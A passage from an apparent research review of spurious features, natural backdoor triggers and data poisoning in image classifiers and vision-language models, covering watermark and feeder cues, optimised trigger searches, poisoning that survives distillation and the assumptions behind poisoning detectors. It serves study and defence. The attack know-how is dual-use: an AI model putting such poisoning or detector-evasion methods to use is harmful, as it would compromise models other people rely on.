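A feeder can then no longer raise the score for "hummingbird". The correction keeps negative contributions, because these may mean something different. It requires no retraining or new labels. To apply it to another network, the researchers find the direction in that network's measurements that correlates most strongly with $\alpha_l^{(k)}$ across the class's training images.

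SpuFix raised the robust ResNet50's score from 0.630 to 0.763. The gains were smaller in stronger models. VOLO-D5, trained on the 1,000 classes alone, improved from 0.882 to 0.907, and the CLIP-pretrained ViT-L improved only from 0.912 to 0.914.

SpuFix lowered the robust ResNet50's ordinary accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues consider some of that loss desirable, because the model had been relying on spurious features to classify some pictures correctly. In the cropped test pictures for "balance beam" and "puck", for example, the object is often out of view. They describe the loss in leading models as at most 0.1 points, although their full results include two versions of ResNet50 that lost 0.4. A more serious limit is that SpuFix can only remove spurious features that somebody has already found.

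Removing one cue can also make a model rely more on another. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) demonstrates this with composite pictures of birds in which both the background and a stock-photo watermark usually match the type of bird. Training a ResNet50 to ignore the background lowered its accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on the group of pictures that tests reliance on the watermark. Training it to ignore the watermark lowered its accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on the group that tests reliance on the background. Because the researchers planted both cues, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary collections.

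Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, compare ways of removing a cue from newer image models, including CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. These methods find a direction $v$ that represents the cue and subtract whatever part of the model's internal description $h$ lies along it:

$$\bar h = h - (v^{\top}h)\,v.$$

They also check how removing the cue affects predictions on pictures that never contained it. A linear support vector machine, which draws a boundary between two groups, was the best at separating pictures with the cue from those without it. But removing the direction it found still damaged predictions on unaffected pictures, often more than did methods based on sparse autoencoders, which break the description into many separate features.

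### Watermarks

Some ImageNet images carry watermarks in Chinese characters, which researchers first linked to the class "carton". In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) looked for the same effect across all 1,000 classes and 20 widely used networks.

They made copies of 998 ImageNet pictures, adding a random string of seven characters at a random position in each copy. Separate sets of copies used Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and Arabic numerals. For each class, they measured how well its score separated the copies from the originals, using an AUC $A$. Here $A$ is 1 if the watermarked pictures always score higher, 0 if they always score lower and 0.5 if the watermark makes no consistent difference. Their measure of sensitivity is $\max(A, 1-A)$.

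Chinese characters had a much stronger effect than the others. They raised the scores of "carton", "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has any obvious connection with writing. Latin text mainly affected classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue. Nearly all the networks had some outputs sensitive to Chinese watermarks, and GoogLeNet had the most, with 285 of its 1,000.

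The measure behind the figure of 285 classes counts outputs that fall as well as those that rise, and Bykov and colleagues found classes whose scores consistently drop when Chinese characters are present. An output can also rise reliably and still remain below that of the correct class. An attacker could therefore not necessarily make a model predict all 285 classes.

A 2022 experiment by Zhiheng Li and colleagues, which Bykov and colleagues cite, is a better guide to the practical effect. Adding transparent Chinese watermarks to ImageNet's validation pictures lowered the models' performance by 10.6% on average. This figure includes new mistakes of every class, not just pictures that turned into "carton", whose share would correspond to a trigger success rate.

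Watermarks complicate the search for poisoned data because, much like digital triggers, they are added to a photograph after it is taken. Whoever published the pictures presumably added them for ordinary commercial reasons. An inspector who finds the same characters on many pictures of cartons has found a real weakness, but not necessarily an attack.

The weakness can also pass to models built for other purposes, since developers often reuse a network trained on ImageNet and train only a new last layer. Bykov and colleagues reused DenseNet-161 this way for Caltech-256, a smaller collection of object pictures. When they left out the 0.5% of internal measurements most sensitive to Chinese characters, the new model became much less sensitive to the characters. Leaving out up to 10% did not significantly reduce accuracy.

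### Current vision-language models

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that the problem feeders caused in older classifiers persists in a different form in vision-language models, which report objects that aren't in a picture when someone asks about them. These models reply in words, so they can answer that a picture shows a feeder and no bird. That the problem persists anyway suggests that feeders didn't mislead older classifiers only because no better class was available.

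Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, asked several models whether a picture contained a given object, and used the same 100 classes as Spurious ImageNet. GPT-4 first suggested things that often accompany each object. An object detector then ranked pictures without the object by how clearly they showed each of these things, and the researchers compared the 50 highest-ranked pictures with the 50 lowest-ranked. They repeated the test on COCO with 100 pictures at each end. An updated version of the study includes Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from February 2026. The table gives the share of pictures in which a model wrongly reported the object:

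| Model | ImageNet, cue present | ImageNet, cue absent | COCO, cue present | COCO, cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 12.1% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.8% | 1.9% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.2% | 0.2% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

These percentages are for the most misleading cue in each class, so a typical cue would cause fewer errors. The researchers warn against using the percentages to rank models. Even so, the newer of the two Qwen models made fewer of these errors on COCO but more on ImageNet, which gives no sign of steady improvement. The bird feeder appears again as the strongest cue for "bird" in LLaVA, another open model.

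Changing the question helped little. Hosseini and colleagues asked for a description first, warned the model about misleading backgrounds, and named the strongest cue, but a gap remained in every case. They also found a similar bias in a simple classifier that used only the output of the model's image-processing component, which suggests that the problem arises at least partly before the language model is involved.

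*DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) ran a much larger search than the earlier Spurious ImageNet. It looked through Re-LAION-5B for pictures that would make a model wrongly answer yes to "Can you see a leopard in this image?" or to the same question about 379 other objects. One version adjusted an image generator until its picture misled the model but an object detector found no leopard in it, then retrieved real photographs that resembled the picture. *DASH* kept only groups of similar photographs that repeatedly caused the error.

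They found more than 19,000 such groups for three models, containing about 950,000 pictures. Some are easy to explain, such as sheet music for "cello" or mountainsides for "ptarmigan". Others are stranger, such as beads for "leopard". In a hand check of 3,800 pictures, 5.2% did contain the object and 7.8% were ambiguous, so most of the errors are real.

The same pictures misled newer models less often. On average, they fooled the most susceptible of the other models 60% of the time, Qwen2-VL-72B 18% of the time and Llama 3.2 11% of the time. Within the Qwen2-VL family, a language model ten times larger made almost no difference. Augustin and colleagues then built a harder test from pictures that fooled both Qwen2-VL and Llama 3.2. GPT-4o-mini, which was not used to choose them, still reported the object in 23% of the pictures that lacked it.

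Training on other pictures from the search raised the score of PaliGemma, one of the three original models, from 56.4% to 68.0% on the harder test, but made the model slightly worse at captioning and at answering general questions.

Because these tests look for pictures that cause errors, they exaggerate how often a user would meet one. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of the actual rate. It started with 55,911 questions about pictures from existing benchmarks, of which GPT-4o got 11,225 wrong. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of its errors to misleading cues, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases, about 0.3% of all the questions. The true share could be higher, since the reviewers saw only the errors that GPT-4o had flagged.

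The cases that do exist are hard for models. Yang and colleagues kept 124 of them, such as an umbrella that makes a model answer "rainy" on a sunny day. OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, got 29% of these right, compared with 85% of ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Random guessing would have scored 41%, but that comparison is harsh because the researchers selected questions with a tempting wrong answer. Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score from 16% to 42%, a better result than Hosseini and colleagues got from similar instructions.

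Most of this evidence shows that certain pictures cause errors, but not that co-occurring objects are the reason. In *Causal-HalBench*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the cause more directly. They replaced one object in COCO photographs with something that rarely appears in such a scene, then asked models again about the rest of the picture. Kimi-VL's accuracy on an object that was still there fell from 91.0% to 85.6%. Its accuracy on absent objects that usually accompany the replaced one rose from 75.2% to 85.4%, so the original object had been leading the model to report objects that usually appear with it. Flaws in the edited pictures could explain some of the fall, but they are a less plausible explanation for the rise.

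*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) named the strong links between objects and backgrounds in COCO as an important cause of such errors. For large vision-language models, however, nobody has a figure like the 15% for feeders and hummingbirds. Yang and colleagues note that labelling every possible cue in web-scale training data is impractical, so researchers infer the correlation from the model's mistakes or count it in a much smaller dataset.

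Broader expectations about the world can also mislead newer models. *CDH-Bench* (2026) tests models on pictures that conflict with common sense in an object's attributes, the number of objects or the relations between them. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-5.4 answered correctly for 64% of the conflicting pictures and 93% of the ordinary ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no such weakness on these questions, scoring 90% and 88%, but on multiple-choice questions its accuracy fell from 89% for ordinary pictures to 82% for conflicting ones. The difference between the two models suggests that a capable model need not have this weakness. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

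### What an attacker could do with a natural trigger

The training data determines which class a natural trigger produces. A feeder can make a model predict "hummingbird", and graffiti can make it predict "freight car", but an attacker who wants a different prediction would have to find another feature or compute a patch of pixels that produces it.

Most attacks also need the trigger to work while another object is in view. Spurious ImageNet deliberately leaves out the class object and seldom tests whether a feature can override a different object. In two of the pictures that Neuhaus and colleagues show, however, bees are sitting on a feeder, and all four classifiers label the image "hummingbird" although "bee" is also a class. A grasshopper among leaves is similarly labeled "koala".

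These examples show that a feature can override a real object, but not that it usually does. The researchers chose them because all four classifiers had failed on them, and a bee takes up little of the picture beside a feeder. To measure a trigger success rate comparable to the 58% and 68% in the relabelling experiments, researchers would need photographs of many different objects with and without a feeder. Neuhaus and colleagues changed a classifier's answer by using an image generator to add only spurious features of the class they wanted. Their method edits each picture separately, so it is closer to a digital trigger than to an object someone could put in front of a camera.

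A watermark is easier to use, since an attacker can add it to almost any picture without hiding the object. It suits an attacker who only wants the classifier to fail more often, but it is less dependable for producing a particular class. With a vision-language model, the attacker gets a false "yes" about one object, which is useful only if a system queries the model about that object and acts on the answer. The attacker could run the search in *DASH* on a freely available model and try the resulting pictures on another, though this would be less reliable against newer models, where success rates are lower.

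Despite these limits, the attacker has the advantage of needing no access to the training data. Every image file can match its original hash and every label can be correct, so checking hashes and labels would not reveal the problem. Retraining on the same collection is unlikely to help, because classifiers with quite different designs learned many of the same features from ImageNet.

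## Small patches and statistical patterns that act as triggers without poisoning

Models can respond to things a person would recognise in a photograph, such as bird feeders, watermarks and tennis balls. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that a small change to a test picture can be enough to make an ImageNet model label it "tennis ball". Models can also respond to patterns that a person wouldn't recognise as anything, and an attacker who has a copy of the model can search for these patterns.

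Tao and colleagues ran such a search on a VGG16 model trained on ImageNet, taken from the official website of the machine-learning library PyTorch. They found a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, that made the model assign 93.82% of ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures to one class, even though nobody had poisoned the training data. For comparison, they show a patch trigger of about 48 by 48 pixels that other researchers had planted in an ImageNet model by poisoning.

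### Searching a finished model for a trigger

If $\delta$ is a pattern the size of the picture $x$, and $m$ is a mask that marks where the pattern goes, the picture with the patch is

$$T(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The original pixel remains where the mask is 0, and the pattern replaces it where the mask is 1. An attacker who poisons data chooses $m$ and $\delta$ and then gets the model to learn them. Tao and colleagues kept the model fixed and adjusted $m$ and $\delta$ until the model gave the answer they wanted.

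They set four conditions for a "backdoor vulnerability". The model has to be accurate on ordinary pictures, the trigger has to produce the attacker's class, the same trigger has to work on most pictures, and a person has to see the same class as before. If $H(x)$ is a person's answer, $y_p$ is the attacker's class, and $\eta$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are small thresholds, the conditions become three limits on the average loss:

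$$\mathbb{E}\,[l(y, F_\theta(x))] \le \eta, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[l(y_p, F_\theta(T(x)))] \le \tau, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,[l(H(x), H(T(x)))] \le \gamma.$$

The limit $\tau$ covers two of the conditions, because a trigger that worked on only a few pictures would leave the average loss high. None of the limits depends on whether somebody planted the trigger.

A program cannot compute $H$, so the search instead limits the size of the change, $d(x, T(x))$, to roughly $\beta$. It looks for the trigger that minimises

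$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, l(y_p, F_\theta(T(x))) + \lambda k \left(\frac{d(x,T(x))}{\beta}\right)^{b} \right],$$

where $\lambda$ and $k$ set the weight of the penalty and $b$ is greater than 1, so that the penalty climbs steeply as the change grows. For most kinds of trigger, the search needed only 300 pictures for an ImageNet model and 100 for a CIFAR-10 model.

The kind of trigger depends on how $d$ measures the change. If $d$ counts the altered pixels, the trigger is a patch. If $d$ is the largest change to any one pixel, the trigger is a faint overlay. If $d$ compares a neural network's internal representations of the pictures, the trigger can be a change of style, such as a photographic filter. Tao and colleagues also tried a measure that no earlier attack had used, based on how quickly brightness varies across the picture. The resulting trigger resembles raindrops or ripples on water, and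 it worked on an average of 89.4% of pictures across 20 models.

### What the search found

The search covered 56 normally trained models: 40 classified images, 14 classified text and two analysed program code. It found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" could reverse the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

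Success varied widely with the kind of trigger. These are averages over the 20 CIFAR-10 models, for triggers meant to work on pictures of any class:

| Trigger | Change to the picture | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Composite | Half of it replaced with part of another picture | 99.95% |
| Patch | A small area replaced | 88.31% |
| Reflection | A faint second image, as if in glass | 79.72% |
| Filter | A different colour style | 67.99% |
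| WaNet | Slight warping | 31.50% |

The composite result is weak evidence of a hidden flaw. If half of a car picture shows an airplane, a person might not call it a car either, so the trigger arguably fails the condition about human perception. Tao and colleagues call this result unsurprising. They conclude that the warping attack has no natural counterpart because such distortions do not occur in real scenes.

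The other figures may also overstate the attack's success. Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes per model and report the maximum success rate, so an attacker who needs a particular class might do worse. They also measured success on the whole test set. If that includes pictures that already belong to the target class, about ten percentage points of the success rate in CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, could be reached without the trigger having any effect. The effect is negligible in ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so the 93.82% for VGG16 does not have this problem.

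Tao and colleagues ran the downloaded models through three existing scanners designed to find planted backdoors by reconstructing their triggers. Neural Cleanse found 24 natural backdoors, ABS found 53 and DualTanh found 65. All of these had patch triggers, whereas the 315 found by the new search include overlays and style changes, which the scanners were not designed to find. The comparison therefore shows that the new search covers more kinds of trigger, but not that it is five times better at finding any one kind. The total of 315 also depends on how many kinds of trigger and target classes the researchers tried.

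### The overlap with universal adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a picture, usually too faint to notice, that an attacker calculates to make a model give a wrong answer. In 2017, Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues described universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that each mislead a model on most pictures. One could therefore object that Tao and colleagues rediscovered universal perturbations and called them backdoors.

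They reply that a universal perturbation has no particular target class, must be imperceptible, and changes only pixel values, within a fixed limit. Patches and style changes fall outside that definition. Tao, Cheng and colleagues repeated this argument in the version published in 2024, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, but called the backdoors "inherent" instead of "natural". They also left out the two program-code models, though the total stayed at 315.

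The reply is convincing about the range of triggers but less so about the patch on VGG16. Giving a universal perturbation a target class only requires putting $y_p$ into the loss. Security researchers already used "adversarial patch" to mean a visible pattern that misleads a model, and PatchCleanser, one of the defences Tao and colleagues tested, is designed to stop such patches. When Reese and colleagues ran a similar search on models from the IARPA programme, they called it a patch attack and treated it as an ordinary adversarial attack.

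The boundary between backdoor triggers and perturbations made separately for each picture is also unclear. Tao and colleagues exclude such perturbations because a backdoor has to use the same trigger on every picture. But they accept "dynamic" triggers, in which a fixed function computes a different pattern and position for each picture. If the function is complex enough, requiring a uniform trigger excludes very little.

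The name matters most to people deciding whether a model is safe to use. Under the four conditions, all 56 models have backdoors, so the word "backdoor" no longer distinguishes sabotaged models from untouched ones. Reese and colleagues prefer "natural vulnerabilities" because, they argue, "trojan" implies an intention to manipulate the model, whereas a misleading feature can exist without anyone having used it for an attack. However, the executive summary of the same report still refers to "Natural Trojans".

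### Whether the dataset is the cause

Tao and colleagues think these weaknesses come mainly from the training data. To test this, they took eight CIFAR-10 networks from one online repository and built four triggers that worked on three of them (a VGG13, a ResNet18 and a GoogLeNet). Two of the triggers changed a picture locally, and two changed its style. In each pair, one trigger was meant for pictures of any class and the other for pictures of a single class. Tao and colleagues then applied the triggers to the other five networks.

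On the new networks, most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of the pictures. The style trigger for pictures of any class worked on only about half with a ResNet34, a DenseNet169 and an Inception-v3. Random guessing would give the target class 10% of the time. The triggers therefore do not depend on one network's random starting point or exact design.

This does not show that the dataset is responsible, because the networks had other things in common, any of which could produce similar weaknesses. All eight were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Of the five test networks, all except the DenseNet belonged to the same families as the three used to build the triggers. All eight also came from one repository, so they may have had similar training settings.

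A better test would keep the network design and training settings the same but change the data. If triggers built on CIFAR-10 networks failed on networks trained with different pictures of the same ten classes, the dataset would be a much more likely cause. Tao and colleagues varied the architecture and the training procedure, and concluded that these matter less because the backdoors persisted. But the backdoors would also persist if the cause were something all of their networks shared.

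Even if the dataset is the main cause, the experiment does not identify which pictures are responsible. Tao and colleagues suspect that the networks learn misleading low-level features and suggest more diverse data as a remedy.

In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched ImageNet for patterns strongly linked to particular labels. A search through many patterns and 1,000 classes will turn up some strong links by luck, so they used statistical controls to discard links that could have arisen by chance. They used the remaining patterns to construct changes intended to push pictures towards a particular class, without optimising an attack against the target model or a substitute for it.

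They report that these changes altered predictions in predictable ways, were more targeted than generic image corruptions, and worked across architectures. This is more direct evidence of the dataset's role than the transfer test, because the changes came from the data and not from a network that might share a design with the target. But, as with watermarks, a class's score can rise without the class becoming the model's top prediction, so a predictable change does not by itself show that a trigger is reliable.

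Mandal and colleagues recommend that dataset audits treat misleading correlations as a possible means of attack as well as a source of bias. Such an audit would start from statistics, because the patterns may not be anything an annotator would think to label.

### Retraining against natural triggers

Defences made for planted backdoors did badly against natural ones. STRIP mixes an incoming picture with many others and checks whether the model's prediction stays suspiciously stable. Against patches meant to work on pictures of any class, it missed fewer than 20% of attacks on only three of 20 ImageNet models. Tao and colleagues think this is because natural triggers use features that the model learned through ordinary training, so mixing in other pictures disrupts them as much as any other feature. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons that respond little to clean pictures and then retrains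 the model, also had little effect.

A method called model hardening worked better. It generates new triggers while the model trains and teaches the model to give the right answer anyway. The table shows the results for one CIFAR-10 model. "Sunlight" is a style trigger that makes the picture look as if it was taken at sunrise:

| Version of the model | Clean accuracy | Patch | Filter | Sunlight | Composite |
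|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.07% | 94.99% | 47.56% | 89.87% | 100% |
| Hardened against patches | 91.04% | 26.93% | 35.93% | 73.28% | 100% |
| Hardened against style changes | 92.02% | 82.12% | 0.00% | 35.83% | 100% |

Hardening against patches cut their success by more than two-thirds but lowered accuracy by two percentage points, slightly more than the "less than 2%" that Tao and colleagues state. Hardening against either patches or style changes gave limited protection against the other. Neither kind of hardening affected composite triggers, perhaps because these contain real parts of another object, not low-level patterns. A defender would therefore have to anticipate which kinds of trigger an attacker might use.

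In the 2022 preprint, the researchers wrote that hardening can remove the backdoors they studied. By 2024 they wrote only that it "might remove inherent backdoors to some extent", which fits the table better. Hardening also leaves the dataset unchanged, so if the data is the main cause of the weaknesses, the next model trained on it in the usual way will probably have them too.

### Properties that every dataset contains

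A trigger can be natural even when its link to the attacker's class is not. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *INK*, used image variance, a measure of contrast that anyone can calculate for any picture. If $G_{jk}$ is the grey value of the pixel in row $j$ and column $k$, and $\bar G$ is the average over a picture with $h$ rows and $w$ columns, the variance is

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{hw-1}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\sum_{k=1}^{w}\left(G_{jk}-\bar G\right)^2.$$

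Unlike the patches, this attack needs poisoning. In one version, the attacker selects the 1% of training pictures with the highest variance and relabels them as the target class. The attacker can later activate the backdoor by raising the contrast of any picture. In another version, the attacker alters pixels and leaves the labels correct.

A trigger as common as high contrast can survive distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model. A developer who distrusts the teacher's training data can train the student on a smaller, trusted set of pictures. This usually removes a backdoor, because the trigger never appears in those pictures. But any trusted set will include some high-contrast pictures, which the teacher misclassifies, and the student learns to copy those errors.

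In tests on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, four earlier attacks succeeded at most 3.5% of the time after distillation. The relabelling version of INK succeeded at least 99% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 85% to 100% of the time on the traffic signs, so careful records of where the trusted pictures came from would not have protected the student. A practical drawback of the attack is that, with a threshold set at the top 1%, about one ordinary picture in a hundred will set off the backdoor by accident if new pictures resemble the training set.

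Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, used biases already present in deployed models. Their attacker can only submit pictures and read the model's outputs. Their program searches for changes to brightness, colour or shape that make a classifier's scores differ between two groups of pictures. The attacker then uses those scores for a different classification task. They used a handwritten-digit classifier to distinguish letters and a commercial-grade filter for sexual content to sort faces by demographic group.

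This required no change to the training data or the model, but it is further from a backdoor in the usual sense because the attacker supplies the pictures and interprets the scores. Nobody else necessarily receives a wrong answer. The work is stronger evidence that models retain information about things they were never meant to classify than that an object in the scene could fool a classifier.

### Clean models that look backdoored

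Natural triggers can also cause problems without an attacker. Some detectors search for a trigger, so they might flag a clean model as poisoned if it has an effective natural patch. Reese and colleagues asked whether this explained the false alarms in the IARPA programme.

They looked for clean models that at least half of the competing teams had misclassified with their best detectors. Across 12 rounds of the competition, 126 of the 1,730 clean models, or about 7%, met this criterion. The share was between 4% and 14% in nine rounds and no more than 3% in the other three. The affected models tended to have had more adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small malicious changes, though not in every round.

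In some rounds, particular training datasets were also overrepresented. In a text classification round, for example, half of the 36 affected models were trained on the same dataset of grocery reviews, one of 11 datasets used in that round. The dataset may have contained misleading shortcuts, or the detectors may have performed poorly on models trained on unusual data. Reese and colleagues did not test which explanation was right.

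They then searched for patches in models that classified pictures of traffic signs. They placed some patches on the background and others on the sign. The smallest patches on the sign imitated the coloured polygons that the programme had planted as triggers. In backdoored models, the search sometimes recovered the planted trigger. When they excluded those cases, the success rates for clean and backdoored models were similar.

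None of the remaining natural patches of the same type as the planted triggers succeeded more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost every time. Reese and colleagues concluded that natural and planted triggers were effectively different classes of attack, and that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to have distorted the programme's results. They also said a weaker natural trigger could still be dangerous where even occasional errors matter.

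The tests behind Tao and colleagues' 93.82% and this 80% ceiling were quite different, so the two figures don't necessarily conflict. The traffic-sign models had some training against adversarial attacks, and the patches had to survive simulated rain, fog and other changes. Reese and colleagues also mostly report the median of five attempts, while Tao and colleagues report the best trigger they found. The lower figures are probably a better guide to the risk for a hardened model under realistic conditions, but not for an ordinary model downloaded from the internet.

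### Shortcuts in satellite pictures

Reese and colleagues also studied dataset shortcuts, which are closer to the co-occurring objects in ordinary photographs. In their hypothetical example, a classifier learns to associate soccer fields with schoolyards. Someone who wanted to hide a military base could build a soccer field there, and the classifier might then label the site a school. The field would be a natural trigger visible to anyone, but Reese and colleagues did not test this case.

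Their experiment used Functional Map of the World, a collection of over a million satellite pictures labelled by type of facility. They trained a classifier that was right 67% of the time, then asked whether its errors depended on cloud cover, the hour, the month or the map zone. If $e_y(z)$ is the error rate on pictures of class $y$ in which an attribute has the value $z$, the effect of changing the attribute from $z'$ to $z$ is

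$$e_y(z) - e_y(z').$$

They divided this difference by its expected random variation, so that a large difference based on only a few pictures would not get a high score. For military facilities, the difference in error rate between pictures taken from 8 to 9 o'clock and those taken at other times had a score above 14. For a group of five neighbouring map zones, the score was 15.5.

These differences are too large to be chance alone, even though the researchers tried many time windows and groups of zones and kept the highest scores. It is less certain whether the hour or the map zone causes the errors. The analysis assumes that the attributes are independent, but a satellite often passes over a region at about the same time of day, so the two results may partly reflect the same pictures.

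An attacker would also find these shortcuts hard to use. The score measures mistakes of any kind, not mistakes that favour a chosen class, and the owner of a military base cannot decide when a satellite passes overhead. Reese and colleagues suggest comparing models' scores with how often detectors wrongly flag those models, but leave this to future work, so it remains a hypothesis that shortcuts in the data cause false alarms.

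## Why training data alone may not show whether a correlation was planted

Suppose that 40 of the cat photographs in a public dataset show a cat wearing a hat. The cats' owners may have taken the pictures and uploaded them for fun, or an attacker may have staged and uploaded the same 40 pictures so that models would associate hats with cats. The files and labels are identical in both cases. A detector whose only input is the dataset $S$ therefore gives the same answer $d(S)$ in both, so it either reports an attack in the first case, where there was none, or misses the attack in the second.

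Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about how image data is distributed, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from a feature that was already there. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) proves a similar result outside image data, for machine controllers designed from recorded measurements. An attacked recording can be identical to an attack-free one, so a detector that passes the attack-free recording also passes the attacked one.

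One might reply that 40 hats are too many to be innocent. Bayes' rule shows what this reply needs:

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{planted}\mid S]}{\Pr[\text{natural}\mid S]} = \frac{\Pr[S\mid \text{planted}]}{\Pr[S\mid \text{natural}]} \times \frac{\Pr[\text{planted}]}{\Pr[\text{natural}]}.$$

The dataset affects the odds only through the first ratio on the right. To estimate that ratio, an inspector must know how often cats wear hats in ordinary uploads and what an attacker would be likely to do. The inspector can't get the ordinary frequency of hats from the dataset, because its hat count may include hats the attacker planted.

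The argument applies fully to clean-label poisoning, but relabelled poisoning leaves a mismatch that a person can see, such as a table labelled "chair". Recognising the mismatch does require outside knowledge of what chairs look like. A single mismatch could be an ordinary labelling mistake, but such mistakes would not easily explain why every table with a pencil on it has the same wrong label.

### Hats and tennis balls

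Khaddaj and colleagues illustrate the argument with two examples from ImageNet. The first is their own attack, in which they pasted hats onto correctly labelled cats. They generated the hats with 3DB, a program for producing test scenes, and varied how many cats had one. After training, putting a hat on something else made the model more likely to predict "cat".

The experiment shows that an everyday object can act as a trigger while every label stays correct. It doesn't reproduce the two identical histories, because someone could notice that the object was pasted in. The researchers call the pictures "at least somewhat" realistic and suggest that careful editing or an image generator would make the changes harder to spot.

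The second is the tennis ball, which can change an ImageNet model's prediction without any change to the training data. The researchers argue that this would be a backdoor attack under most definitions. They also cite earlier work in which adding antlers to pictures of other things made CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

These natural triggers are part of the target class or the class object itself, so a model that responds to them has partly learned what it should. The hummingbird feeder is a better example because a feeder isn't a bird and an attacker could have chosen it for that reason.

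### Four assumptions behind existing defences

If the training data alone can't show whether a correlation was planted, every working detector must rely on an additional assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by four kinds of assumption and describe how each can fail.

Many defences assume that a trained network represents poisoned and clean pictures differently, so they search its internal representations for a group of pictures that lies apart from the rest. An attacker who knows this can design poisoned pictures whose representations mix with the clean ones, as Xiangyu Qi and colleagues did in 2022. A separate group is also weak evidence of an attack, because harmless subgroups, such as pictures of hummingbirds at feeders, can lie apart too.

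Other defences assume the trigger has a particular form. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small change to the picture, but an attacker can choose a larger but still unremarkable trigger, such as a hat.

Charles Jin and colleagues (2021) assumed that training on poisoned examples does not help a model classify clean ones. This is reasonable when the poisoned examples are mislabelled, such as a table labelled "chair". It may not hold when the labels are correct, because a picture of a cat in a hat, labelled "cat", can help a model recognise other cats.

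The fourth assumption is that, in the clean data, the features that matter appear in many more pictures than the attacker can change. A method from Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi (2021) works well only if this is true. They divided the training set into separate parts, trained a model on each and let the models vote. Changing one picture can affect only one model, so a small number of changes cannot overturn a large enough majority. Khaddaj and colleagues think the assumption is unrealistic because many useful features are rare. They also note that the method can guarantee protection against only a few poisoned examples if it is to remain competitively accurate. The method limits the influence of any small group of pictures, whether an attacker or a cat owner supplied them, so it does not show whether a correlation was planted.

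### How to measure the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To make this precise, they define a feature as a function $\phi$ that gives 1 if an image has some property and 0 if it does not. Its support is the set of training examples that have the property:

$$\Phi(S) = \{(x,y)\in S : \phi(x)=1\}.$$

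For the hats, $\phi$ detects a hat and, if no other pictures show one, the support is the 40 photographs.

The margin measures how well a model does on one example. It is the model's score for the example's label minus its highest score for any other class. If $z$ is an image with its label, $f(z;S')$ is the margin on $z$ after training on a subset $S'$ of the data. A relabelled picture has the attacker's label, so a high margin on it means that the attack is working.

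The output function $g_\phi(k)$ is the average margin on examples with the feature when the training subset contains exactly $k$ such examples:

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\;\mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[\,f(z;S') \;\big|\; |\Phi(S')|=k,\; z\notin S'\,\big].$$

The condition $z\notin S'$ leaves out models that trained on the very example under test. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

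$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k).$$

If the average margin rose from 1.0 with 20 examples to 1.2 with 21, the feature's strength at 20 examples would be 0.2. The researchers expect pictures of a rare dog breed to form a strong feature, because each new one helps the model recognise the breed. They expect "sky" or "grass" to be weak features.

To measure these quantities, they put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, 500 in all, and relabelled them as one class. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data. The halves contained different numbers of red squares, so the researchers could group the models by that number and average the margins.

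The margin on pictures with the red square grew as the number of red squares increased, while the margin on pictures without it stayed about the same.

### A detector for the strongest feature

If $p$ training examples contain the trigger $\phi_p$ and each model trains on a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, a typical model sees about $\alpha p$ of them. The assumption is that, for some $\delta>0$ and every other feature $\phi$ with the same number of examples,

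$$s_{\phi_p}(\alpha p) \ge s_\phi(\alpha p) + \delta.$$

Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the planted feature is the strongest in the dataset. They argue that it must be strong for the attack to work. The model's margin on pictures with the trigger should be low when it trains on no poisoned examples and high when it trains on all of them, so the margin must rise steeply somewhere in between. If another feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no basis for singling out the planted one.

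The justification has two gaps. First, the margin has to rise somewhere between 0 and $p$ examples, but the assumption requires a steep rise at $\alpha p$. Second, the justification fits relabelled pictures better than correctly labelled ones. A model can usually recognise a cat in a hat without having seen any hats, so the margin on correctly labelled pictures may be high from the start.

Measuring the strength of every conceivable feature directly would be hopeless. The detector instead uses datamodels, which predict the result of training from the list of examples in the training subset. For each example $z$, a datamodel gives every training example $i$ a weight $w_{z,i}$, and the sum of the weights of the examples in $S'$ approximates the margin $f(z;S')$. If the dataset has $n$ examples, the strength of a feature with support $\Phi$ is then roughly

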